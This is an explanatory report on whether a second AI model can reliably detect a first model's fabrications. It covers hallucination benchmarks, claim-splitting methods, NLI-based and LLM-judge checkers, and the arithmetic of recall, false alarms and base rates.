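# Can a second AI model reliably catch a first model's fabrications?

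## What counts as a fabrication and what a checker can see

A large language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its false statements read as smoothly as its true ones. A common remedy is to ask a second model whether the text is accurate. The first model is called the generator, and the second model (in some systems a simpler program) is called the checker.

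UK business leaders are using one AI to fact-check another, according to research by the company GWI reported in the trade publication IT Pro (Woollacott, 2026, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*). AI is an everyday tool for 81% of these leaders, and 56% have relied on AI output for an important decision, only to find out afterwards that it was false or misleading. Some 35% had customer complaints as a result.

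Damien Charlotin's public database had listed 2,292 court cases with AI-fabricated or suspect content by November 2026, according to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a paper about an automated checker that Hobbs and Hinson's company, Genstrata, built. In one case, a US federal court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool proved fictitious.

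### How often current models make things up

What counts as a fabrication depends a good deal on the task. The software company Vectara keeps a public leaderboard for summarisation. It gives each model a passage and instructs it to use only what the passage contains, without drawing inferences or adding outside knowledge. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the passage does not support. This rate excludes passages that a model fails to summarise, so a model could improve its score by refusing difficult ones. Vectara therefore also publishes each model's answer rate.

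Hobbs and Hinson report that on 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Newer models were not consistently better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A program usually produces rates of this kind because there are too many summaries for people to read. Tamber, Bao and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that Vectara's original leaderboard, from 2023, relied on the company's own detection model, HHEM. A figure for how often generators fabricate may therefore come from a checker and include that checker's mistakes.

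AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions without giving them a source document. The questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting.

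The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model with that rate answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, it gives wrong answers to 236 of the remaining 400 and a partial answer or none to the other 164, so it is wrong on about 24% of all the questions. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often even though only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers more of the questions correctly. A good score on one of these tests also implies little about the other, as Gemini 4 Argon shows with 4% here and 12.1% on Vectara's summaries.

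There are reasons to expect fabrication to persist. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that tests which count only correct answers reward guessing over admitting ignorance. It also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that, under a formal definition of hallucination, no language model can avoid it on all inputs. The proof does not establish how low the rate can go in ordinary use, but it suggests that some checking will remain necessary.

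### Fabrication, falsehood and lack of support

A fabrication is a specific claim that the generator states as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source. A claim is a single statement that one can judge on its own as true or false, or as supported or unsupported. Opinions, and guesses presented as guesses, are not fabrications. Omissions are not fabrications either, although a summary can mislead badly by leaving something out.

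"Hallucination" is the more common word, but authors define it differently. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, use it for incorrect "facts" that a model states with high confidence. Vectara applies it by comparing a model's output with the source passage, not with the facts. Müller and colleagues cite a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent definition. They also cite a philosophical objection that the word misdescribes the failure, because a language model produces text without regard to truth and does not misperceive anything.

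Two distinctions matter more than the word. One separates faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. The other divides unfaithful claims into those that contradict the source and those that add something the source never mentions. Suppose a press release states that a drug trial enrolled 120 patients and ended in March, and a generator summarises it:

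- "The trial ended in May" contradicts the release.
- "The trial ran at three hospitals" is an unsupported addition. The release does not mention hospitals, and the statement may well be true.
- "The trial enrolled 120 patients" is faithful. If the release has a misprint and the real number was 112, it is also false.

The definition of fabrication covers all of these, but which ones matter depends on the task. In a summary of a contract or a medical record, an unsupported addition is an error even if it is true, because the reader will assume it came from the document. For a general question with no source, only truth matters. Some surveys make a similar distinction between "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" errors, but the definitions vary. For some writers, intrinsic errors contradict the source, while in Müller and colleagues' summary they are inconsistencies within the output itself.

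In practice, fabrications are often close to the truth. Hobbs and Hinson describe how AI at their own company drafted an outreach message that credited an attorney with litigating an appellate decision the attorney had only written about. The message went out before anyone noticed. Every name in such a sentence can be correct even though the relation between them is invented.

### Three situations a checker can be in

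What a checker can catch depends first on what it has to compare the claim with.

The checker may have the source document, as when it reviews a summary, a set of meeting notes, or an answer that the generator based on retrieved pages. It then has everything it needs to decide whether the document supports the claim. In the example, it can flag both the May date and the three hospitals. It will pass the figure of 120, because that figure appears in the release and nothing there shows that it is a misprint.

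A checker without a document may still be able to consult a search engine, a database or an official registry. A registry of clinical trials could show that the trial enrolled 112 patients at the three hospitals. This lets the checker compare the claim with information beyond the source, but the check can fail if the search finds the wrong record or the record itself is wrong. An empty search result is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the claim is false or only that few people have written about the subject. Müller and colleagues add that no suitable reference material exists for most open-ended advice, reasoning and forecasting. Checks against a supplied document and checks against search results are both grounded checks, meaning that they compare the claim with evidence.

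In the remaining case, the checker has only the text, so its check is reference-free. "The trial ended in May" looks no more suspicious than "the trial ended in March". The checker can use what it learned about the trial in training, but for an obscure trial that may be nothing. It can also use indirect signs, chiefly whether the generator gives the same answer when asked again. Müller and colleagues note that inconsistent answers are a proxy for error. Checking for them misses any error the generator repeats every time.

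In any of these positions, the checker seems to have the easier job because it answers a narrow question about an existing claim, while the generator had to produce that claim from an enormous range of possible sentences. Experiments are needed to determine whether this advantage is large enough for a weaker model to check a stronger one.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker can go wrong by passing a fabrication or flagging a sound claim. The base rate is the share of claims that are fabrications. If 500 of 10,000 claims are fabrications and the other 9,500 are sound, the base rate is 5%.

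Suppose a text contains 10,000 claims, 500 of them fabricated. Recall is the share of fabrications that the checker flags. At 80% recall, it flags 400 and passes 100, so its false-accept rate is 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. At 10%, it flags 950 of the 9,500 sound claims. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fabrications, here 400 of 1,350, or about 30%. The checker passes the other 8,650 claims, 100 of which are fabricated. The check therefore cuts the share of fabrications in the text from 5% to about 1.2%, provided that somebody deals with all 1,350 flags.

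The same arithmetic works for any checker. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*:

- precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))
- share of fabrications among passed claims = (1 − *r*)*b* / ((1 − *r*)*b* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*))

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when fabrications are rare. The checker in the example gets 8,950 of 10,000 verdicts right, or 89.5%, while a useless checker that passes everything gets 95%. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on fabrications and the accuracy on sound claims. The checker in the example has a balanced accuracy of 85% (the average of 80% and 90%), and the useless one has 50%, the same as guessing.

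Balanced accuracy still doesn't show how a checker trades off missed fabrications against false alarms. The first three rows below describe checkers with 85% balanced accuracy, and the last two show the original checker on material with fewer or more fabrications.

| Fabrications in 10,000 claims | Recall | False-alarm rate | Fabrications flagged | Sound claims flagged | Precision | Fabrications among passed claims |
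|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 10% | 400 | 950 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 95% | 25% | 475 | 2,375 | 17% | 0.35% |
| 500 | 72% | 2% | 360 | 190 | 65% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 80% | 10% | 80 | 990 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 10% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% | 18% |

A hospital might accept 2,375 false alarms to reduce missed fabrications to 25, but a newsroom with one fact-checker on duty could not handle that many and would probably choose the checker that raises 550 flags in total.

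The first three rows could describe a single checker at three settings. Many checkers score how suspect a claim looks, and the user sets the threshold above which a claim is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random fabrication gets a more suspect score than a random sound claim. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Drawing the curve as straight lines through the table's three settings gives an AUROC of about 0.93, which is high, but most of the flags at the middle setting are still false alarms.

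The last two rows show the effect of the base rate. The checker has the same error rates in both, but on text with few fabrications, fewer than one in ten of its flags is right, and on text with many, almost a fifth of what it passes is false. Whether a checker is reliable enough to use therefore depends on both of its error rates and on the text it will check. Published hallucination rates can't be used directly as the base rate because they are measured in a different unit. Vectara's leaderboard, for example, counts a whole summary against a model if one of its ten claims is fabricated, even though the other nine are sound.

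Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial checkers, models that answer a set question with a probability instead of writing text, on 29,320 claims with source documents attached. Each caught about 67% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 11% of the supported ones. At those rates, either model would flag 335 fabrications and 1,045 sound claims among the example's 10,000, for a precision of 24%, and 1.9% of the claims it passed would be false. The error rates are averages over eleven datasets, and one model's balanced accuracy ranged from 61% on its worst dataset to 88% on its best.

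## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

The error rates above are per claim, but generators write paragraphs, which usually mix true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that the biographies ChatGPT wrote at the time averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts it did not. An editor given one verdict on the whole text would not know what to correct.

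Most checking systems split the answer into a list of claims, find evidence for each one, judge the claim against that evidence, and combine the verdicts. The checker never examines a claim that is missing from the list, and if the program that writes the list (the extractor) misstates a claim, the checker judges something the generator never said.

### From a biography to a list of claims

Take this invented biography:

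> Tomas Reed is one of the most inspiring architects of his generation. He reached the shortlist for the Halden Prize in 1996 with a library in Bergen, and he won it in 1998. A former colleague says he turned down the city's opera house because of its budget.

The first step is to select the claims that evidence could confirm or refute. "Most inspiring" is an opinion, so the only claim to check in the first sentence is that Reed is an architect. The other two sentences contain only factual claims.

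Next, the extractor restores the context each sentence would lose on its own. "He won it in 1998" becomes "Tomas Reed won the Halden Prize in 1998", and "the city" becomes Bergen. Nearly every reader would take "he" in the last sentence to mean Reed, though grammatically it could be the colleague. The text doesn't make clear whether Reed won with the same library, so the extractor should not add that detail.

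The last step is to split the sentences:

1. Tomas Reed is an architect.
2. Tomas Reed reached the shortlist for the Halden Prize in 1996.
3. The work that put Tomas Reed on the 1996 Halden Prize shortlist was a library in Bergen.
4. Tomas Reed won the Halden Prize in 1998.
5. A former colleague of Tomas Reed says that Reed turned down Bergen's opera house because of its budget.

The fifth claim is awkward because it attributes a statement about Reed's motives to a colleague. Dropping the attribution would leave a claim about those motives that the biography does not make. If the attribution stays, an interview is enough to confirm the claim, even if the colleague was wrong.

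These steps follow Claimify, a claim extractor from Microsoft Research that does more than earlier extractors (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025, *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*).

### What each extractor changed

FActScore splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the percentage of them that a chosen source supports. Min and colleagues had people check biographies of 183 subjects against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71%. Human checking cost $4 per biography, and an automated version estimated the scores with an error below 2%. Those models are out of date, but many later systems copied the method.

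FActScore suited biographies better than other texts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that it leaves pronouns unresolved and extracts everything, including opinions. A successor, SAFE, added one step that rewrites vague references and another that drops irrelevant claims, but Song and colleagues say the second step also discarded claims worth checking. Their extractor, VeriScore, takes only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. It resolves references as it extracts by reading up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after.

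Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the raters were told to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance step to save time and money.

Claimify added a test for ambiguity. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, and the context does not settle it, Claimify extracts no claims from it. This avoids attributing claims to the first model that it may not have made, but any fabrication in that sentence goes unchecked.

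Metropolitansky and Larson compared four claim extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. One extractor, DnD, splits sentences and restores context in a single prompt. For the last column below, they rewrote each extracted claim with its full context, searched for evidence on both the original and the rewrite, and compared the verdicts.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details left out | Claims whose verdict changes with full context |
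|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 13.0% |

VeriScore almost never extracts a claim that the text doesn't make, but it misses 44% of the verifiable details. A checker that catches 80% of the fabrications it receives would therefore catch only about 45% of those in the text (0.56 × 0.80), assuming that VeriScore misses fabrications as often as other details. With Claimify, the figure would be about 70%. Even with the best extractor, the verdict on roughly one claim in nine changes when missing context is added (last column), though some of these changes may come from differences in what the two searches found.

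### How splitting goes wrong

Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York could eventually yield "California exists". Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Such trivial claims are nearly always true, so they raise the share of supported claims without making the answer more accurate.

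An extractor can also make the opposite mistake and drop a qualifier. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a man supports government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, but the extractor records only that he "supports government regulations". A search may then show that he opposes regulation of something else, leading the checker to flag a correct sentence.

Bad splits sometimes have little effect on a checker's scores. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 splits inspected by hand, five of them slight changes of meaning. Correcting them barely changed the overall scores. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends comparing each extracted claim with the original text and dropping any that the text does not support. This does not recover claims that the split left out.

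A text can be false as a whole even when each claim in it is supported separately. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography that combined two men named Dick Hanley, a football figure and a swimmer. Wikipedia supported each fact for one man or the other, so the biography had a FActScore of 100%.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested a related trick on 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. It kept the events of each summary but changed their order, so that a consequence could look like a cause. FActScore, which checks claims separately, did no better than chance at telling altered summaries from unaltered ones when it ran on GPT-4o-mini (AUROC 0.50). The same model did better when it read the whole summary at once, but still not reliably (AUROC 0.64).

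Checking an answer's claims can't detect what the answer leaves out. If the Halden jury had taken back Reed's prize in 2001, all five claims about him could pass, but the biography would still mislead readers by leaving that out. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures omissions by gathering facts from outside sources and counting how many the answer covers. This separate check requires a list of what the answer should contain.

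### When splitting improves the verdict

Splitting a long claim can help because a checker can miss the false part when it judges the claim as a whole. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that if the evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim and contradicts the third, the agreement can outweigh the contradiction. Whether splitting helps depends on the checker and the text. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested the same checkers with and without splitting. MiniCheck and AlignScore are small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim, and GPT-4o-mini is a general model. The figures are balanced accuracy.

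| Material | Checker | No splitting | VeriScore splits | FActScore splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

On short claims, splitting hurt the strong checker and helped the weak one slightly at best. On longer answers, moderate splitting helped a little, but finer splitting did not. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. *A*(*k*) is the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. Without splitting, accuracy is *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the chance that a bad search result spoils the verdict. With splitting, it is *A*(parts) × (1 − *E*), where *E* is larger than *e* because it also covers errors from bad splits and from many more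 searches.

Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 10%. If a strong checker is right on 85% of whole texts and 88% of parts, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 81% to 79%. If a weak checker is right on 60% of whole texts and 75% of parts, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 68%.

Better splits reduce *E*. When Hu and colleagues had a model review and repair FActScore's splits of the ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, so poor splits had caused most of the loss in accuracy.

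The evidence has to be split along with the claims. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) broke 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the passages of news articles relevant to each one. Splitting helped when every small claim came with its own passages. When the model got the same articles for every claim, as it does in many simple systems, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking claims about numbers into sub-questions lowered accuracy because some sub-questions led the model to side issues.

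Splitting an answer into too few claims can also make checking less accurate. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, compared extractors across six test settings. FActScore produced 22.9 claims per text and led to a balanced accuracy of 64.3%, VeriScore produced 8.3 and led to 69.6%, and an extractor they trained to suit its checker produced 8.1 and led to 71.4%. A system that produced only 1.7 claims per text scored 64.7%. On long Microsoft Copilot answers, that system passed 94% of the sound answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. The trained extractor caught 50% of the unsupported answers but also rejected 39% of the sound ones.

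### Many claims in one answer

Even a checker that rarely flags a sound claim will often flag something in a long, correct answer. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that a correct answer with *n* claims gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.95^*n*. For 20 claims, that is 64%. At the 11% false-alarm rate of the two commercial checkers that Hobbs and Hinson tested, it rises to 90%. To keep that chance down to 5%, the checker could wrongly flag only about one sound claim in 390.

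A flag on an answer means little by itself. If a checker catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, a 20-claim answer with one fabrication gets at least one flag 92% of the time, against 64% for an answer with none. These percentages assume that the checker's mistakes are independent, which is unlikely in practice. If an obscure subject confuses the checker throughout one answer, the false alarms are concentrated there and more of the other answers get no flags, but the average is still one false alarm per correct 20-claim answer.

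The rule for combining verdicts on individual claims also affects whether a fabrication is caught. *DeepFact* (2026) counts a sentence as unsupported if any claim in it fails, which catches the most fabrications but raises the most false alarms. Hu and colleagues instead take the harmonic mean of the claims' scores and pass the text if the result is above 0.5. Suppose 19 claims score 0.95 and a fabricated one scores 0.10. The harmonic mean is 20 / (19/0.95 + 1/0.10), or 0.67, so the answer passes despite the fabrication. When the goal is to find errors, reporting the flagged claims is usually better than combining the verdicts.

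### Whole answers, sentences and spans

Checking an answer sentence by sentence keeps more context and produces fewer items to check than splitting it into claims. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks simple sentences whole. In a complicated sentence, it checks each link between two names or things, rewrites the doubtful parts as separate claims and searches again. With GPT-4o-mini, it examined about 18 sentences per answer, while VeriScore extracted 34 claims and SAFE 94. On 2,468 sentences that both it and VeriScore covered, its balanced accuracy was 73.8% and VeriScore's was 74.4%, a difference too small to be significant.

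In a test that did not sort sentences into simple and complicated, one round of checking caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences. Rewriting the doubtful parts and searching again raised this to 52%, but also doubled false alarms from 5.5% to 11%. A sensible compromise is to check whole sentences first and split only those whose results are uncertain.

A finer approach is to ask a model to point to the exact error without first listing the claims. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tests this on more than 1,000 human-annotated examples. The model describes each unsupported detail in its own words, because marking a stretch of text cannot express every kind of error. The best of four large models reached an F1 score of 0.67, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The models often flagged details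 missing from the text they were checking, although they were told to check only what it contained. They also had trouble with details that were true but absent from the source, because these agreed with what the models had learned in training.

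## Checking claims against a supplied document

A checker that has the source document only has to decide whether the document entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the document is. Researchers had models that could recognise entailment, at least between short texts, years before chatbots became common.

### How an NLI model scores a claim

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns probabilities that add up to 1 to three possibilities: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a claim against a document, we use the document as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

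Given the press release about a drug trial that enrolled 120 patients and ended in March, a good NLI model puts most of the probability on entailment for "The trial enrolled 120 patients", contradiction for "The trial ended in May", and neither for "The trial ran at three hospitals". Many checkers use only the entailment probability and flag any claim for which it is below a threshold, so they treat contradictions and unsupported additions alike.

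NLI models learn from large collections of labelled sentence pairs and do almost as well as people on new, similar pairs, but early attempts to check summaries with them failed. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) cites one test in which ready-made NLI models spotted inconsistent summaries with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. In another test, ranking summaries by their NLI scores led to more errors.

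Laban and colleagues blame the length of the texts. The premises used to train NLI models are usually one sentence long, while a news article may have fifty sentences. Even with a short document, a model that processed the whole text at once could make mistakes. In their example, an NLI model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence.

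Their method, SummaC, goes back to single sentences. It splits the document and the summary into sentences, and an ordinary NLI model scores every possible pair. In the example, the entailment probabilities were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
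| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest score** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

SummaC keeps the highest score in each column, because one supporting sentence is enough, and then averages these scores. The summary gets (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3, or 0.67. Without its third sentence it would get 0.985.

Like other combined verdicts, the average can hide a single fabrication in a long summary, so the column scores are more useful for finding errors.

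Taking the highest score in a column can also let a fabricated sentence match by chance. Suppose the NLI model wrongly gives a high score to 1% of unrelated pairs, and these mistakes are independent. A fabricated sentence checked against a fifty-sentence document then has a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of at least one false match. Laban and colleagues therefore trained a second version that uses every score in the column. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 equal ranges between 0 and 1, and a small learned layer turns the counts into one score. This version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of summaries, 5 points better than earlier methods.

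### Claims that need several sentences

Comparing sentences one pair at a time fails when the support for a claim is spread across several sentences. Suppose the press release reports in one paragraph that the trial enrolled 120 patients and in another that 60 patients received the drug. Together these sentences support the claim "Half of the patients received the drug", but neither does alone. The claim scores low against each sentence, so SummaC wrongly flags it.

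AlignScore, a checker from 2023, compares each sentence of the claim with longer stretches of the document. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it cuts the document into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps the best chunk's score for each sentence, and averages those scores. A chunk can hold both sentences about the patients if they are close together. AlignScore was trained on data from seven language tasks, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase.

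Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) argued in *MiniCheck* that such checkers still had trouble with claims that combine several facts, because their training data included few such claims. Real errors of this kind are expensive to collect and label, so the researchers had GPT-4, then a leading model, write examples.

They split a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only in combination, like the two about the patients. It then wrote a document that paraphrased all of these sentences and so supported the claim. To make an unsupported example, GPT-4 rewrote the document without one sentence of a pair. If the sentence about the 60 patients is gone, "Half of the patients received the drug" has no support, even though the document still mentions the patients, the trial and the drug. A model that only looks for matching words would get such examples wrong.

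Tang and colleagues also took human-written documents and had GPT-4 summarise each third of a document in one sentence. They then deleted one sentence of the text at a time and recorded which facts in the summary still had support. The same claim therefore appeared with documents that supported it and with near-copies that did not.

These procedures produced about 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues combined them with 21,000 pairs from an existing NLI collection to train a checker with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On their new benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, the checker reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

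Size explains little of this result. The same 770-million-parameter model scored 61.4% when trained on the NLI collection alone, and an NLI model with 11 billion parameters scored 61.0%. AlignScore rose from 70.4% to 72.7% after further training on the 14,000 synthetic examples, although it had already been trained on 4.7 million others. A small model could match GPT-4 because the task is narrow and the examples focused on what earlier checkers got wrong. Some of its ability also came from GPT-4, which wrote the examples and confirmed that the incomplete documents no longer supported the claims. This was easier than checking a whole document because GPT-4 only had to compare a fact with a few sentences.

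GPT-4 and the small checker had equal averages, but GPT-4 was 8 points better on claims from Wikipedia, and the small checker was 7 points better on answers from search engines. Skill learned on one collection of errors does not always carry over to another. The trained version of SummaC scored only 62.1% on the new benchmark, while the simple version that takes the highest score reached 67.9%.

### The main benchmark in 2026

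LLM-AggreFact is still the usual test for document checkers. It now combines eleven datasets, with 29,320 test claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported. The claims come from summaries of news, interviews and meetings, from answers to questions, and from Wikipedia. The score is the unweighted average of the eleven balanced accuracies, so a dataset with 358 claims counts as much as one with 16,371.

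| System | Maker | Size | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Genstrata | three commercial models | 79.5% |
| Nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion parameters | 79.5% |
| ThinknCheck-Science | University of Pennsylvania | 1 billion | 79.2% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | not given | 78.7% |
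| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | not given | 78.5% |
| ThinknCheck | University of Pennsylvania | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| MiniCheck-7B | Bespoke Labs | 7 billion | 77.4% |

The ThinknCheck figures come from *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026). The GauntletScore figure comes from Hobbs and Hinson, who also collected the other makers' scores from the public leaderboard in November 2026.

ThinknCheck writes a short explanation before its verdict. To train it, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini explain its judgment on each of the 30,400 claims in the benchmark's development set, which is separate from the test claims. They kept the 24,100 explanations that ended in the same verdict as the human label. ThinknCheck was therefore trained on the same datasets that supply the test claims, while the original MiniCheck was not. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims outside the benchmark, ThinknCheck's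 balanced accuracy was only 64.7%, though MiniCheck-7B did no better than chance.

When Rao and colleagues trained the same small model to give only a verdict, it scored 57.5%, which was 20.6 points lower than with explanations. They credit the explanations with the difference, but this probably overstates their effect. The original MiniCheck models also give only a verdict, and versions with 355 million parameters scored about 73% on the ten datasets the benchmark had in 2024. Rao and colleagues' verdict-only model scored 21.7% on SciFact, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so there may also have been a fault in its training or in how its answers were read.

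Checkers remain weak on claims that require arithmetic. Rao and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into 2,634 claims, half of them true, that a checker could verify only by doing the calculation. ThinknCheck got 52% right and MiniCheck-7B 51%. ThinknCheck-Science, which had 398 such claims and 614 scientific ones in its training data, reached 61%. A user whose documents are full of totals and percentages would do better to have an ordinary program recalculate them.

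GauntletScore splits a claim into parts and puts fixed questions about each part to two commercial checking models. Unless both return a high-confidence verdict that the document supports the claim, a general model from a third company answers too. A fixed formula combines the answers, and evidence against a claim counts only when two models agree on it. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, froze the system before the test and ran every test claim once. They have published its verdicts but not its code or the names of the models.

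GauntletScore's lead is not meaningful, because the 95% confidence interval for its score (78.5% to 80.5%) includes the scores of most systems near the top of the table. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore reached 80.0% and its general model alone reached 79.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The system also shows that a checker with a better average can be harder to use. Over the whole test, it caught 77% of the unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 18% of the supported ones. At these rates, in a text with 500 fabrications among 10,000 claims, it would flag 386 fabrications and about 1,720 sound claims, so 18% of its flags would be correct. Either of its two commercial checkers alone would miss about 50 more fabrications but raise over 600 fewer false alarms.

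Every system does much worse on some material. On one dataset of answers to experts' questions, the leading systems all score about 60%. On summaries of full-length news articles, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, and the better of the two commercial checkers it was compared with caught 21. Many of the errors that only GauntletScore caught were single wrong details in otherwise sound summaries, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy also fell from 81% on documents under 200 words to 77% on those of 800 words or more.

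The best scores have risen by only about 4 points since GPT-4's 75.3% in 2024, which was measured on a slightly different set of claims. Some of the remaining errors may be in the human labels. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with 21% of the labels in the development set. Many of those disagreements must be its own mistakes, but people also overlook errors. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues re-examined 500 summaries that annotators of another dataset had marked as consistent, they found errors in 128. If people also missed errors when labeling LLM-AggreFact, a checker loses points for catching them.

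### Dedicated checkers and general models

A document checker can be either a model trained for the job or an LLM judge, which is a general model told to compare the claim with the document. Small dedicated checkers used to be clearly less accurate than the best judges. Tamber and colleagues compared them on four collections of summaries. When each checker read a whole summary at once, GPT-4o averaged 77% balanced accuracy, MiniCheck-7B 74%, and HHEM-2.1-Open, the small detection model behind Vectara's original leaderboard, 66%.

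The size of the judge also mattered. Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, scored 58% with the instruction that worked best for GPT-4o, well below HHEM, a dedicated checker with 110 million parameters. It scored 68% with an instruction that asked about a list of separate claims. A small general model is therefore a poor substitute for a dedicated checker unless someone has tested the instruction.

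In late 2026, the best checkers differ little in accuracy. On Hobbs and Hinson's sample, the general model scored almost 80%, and the two commercial checkers scored 79% and 78%. Their errors differed much more. The general model caught 80% of the unsupported claims, while the commercial checkers caught 67% to 68%, but it also wrongly rejected 20% of the supported claims, about twice the commercial checkers' rate. The general model would be better for a user who mainly fears missed fabrications, unless lowering the commercial checkers' thresholds gave the same result.

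The difference in cost is larger. In the 2024 comparison, MiniCheck cost less than a four-hundredth as much as GPT-4. Prices have changed since, but a smaller model still needs less computing. Hobbs and Hinson cite a panel of ten open models, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, that came within about 2.9 points of a frontier judge at a sixty-fourth of the price. A company can also run a small checker on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send confidential documents elsewhere.

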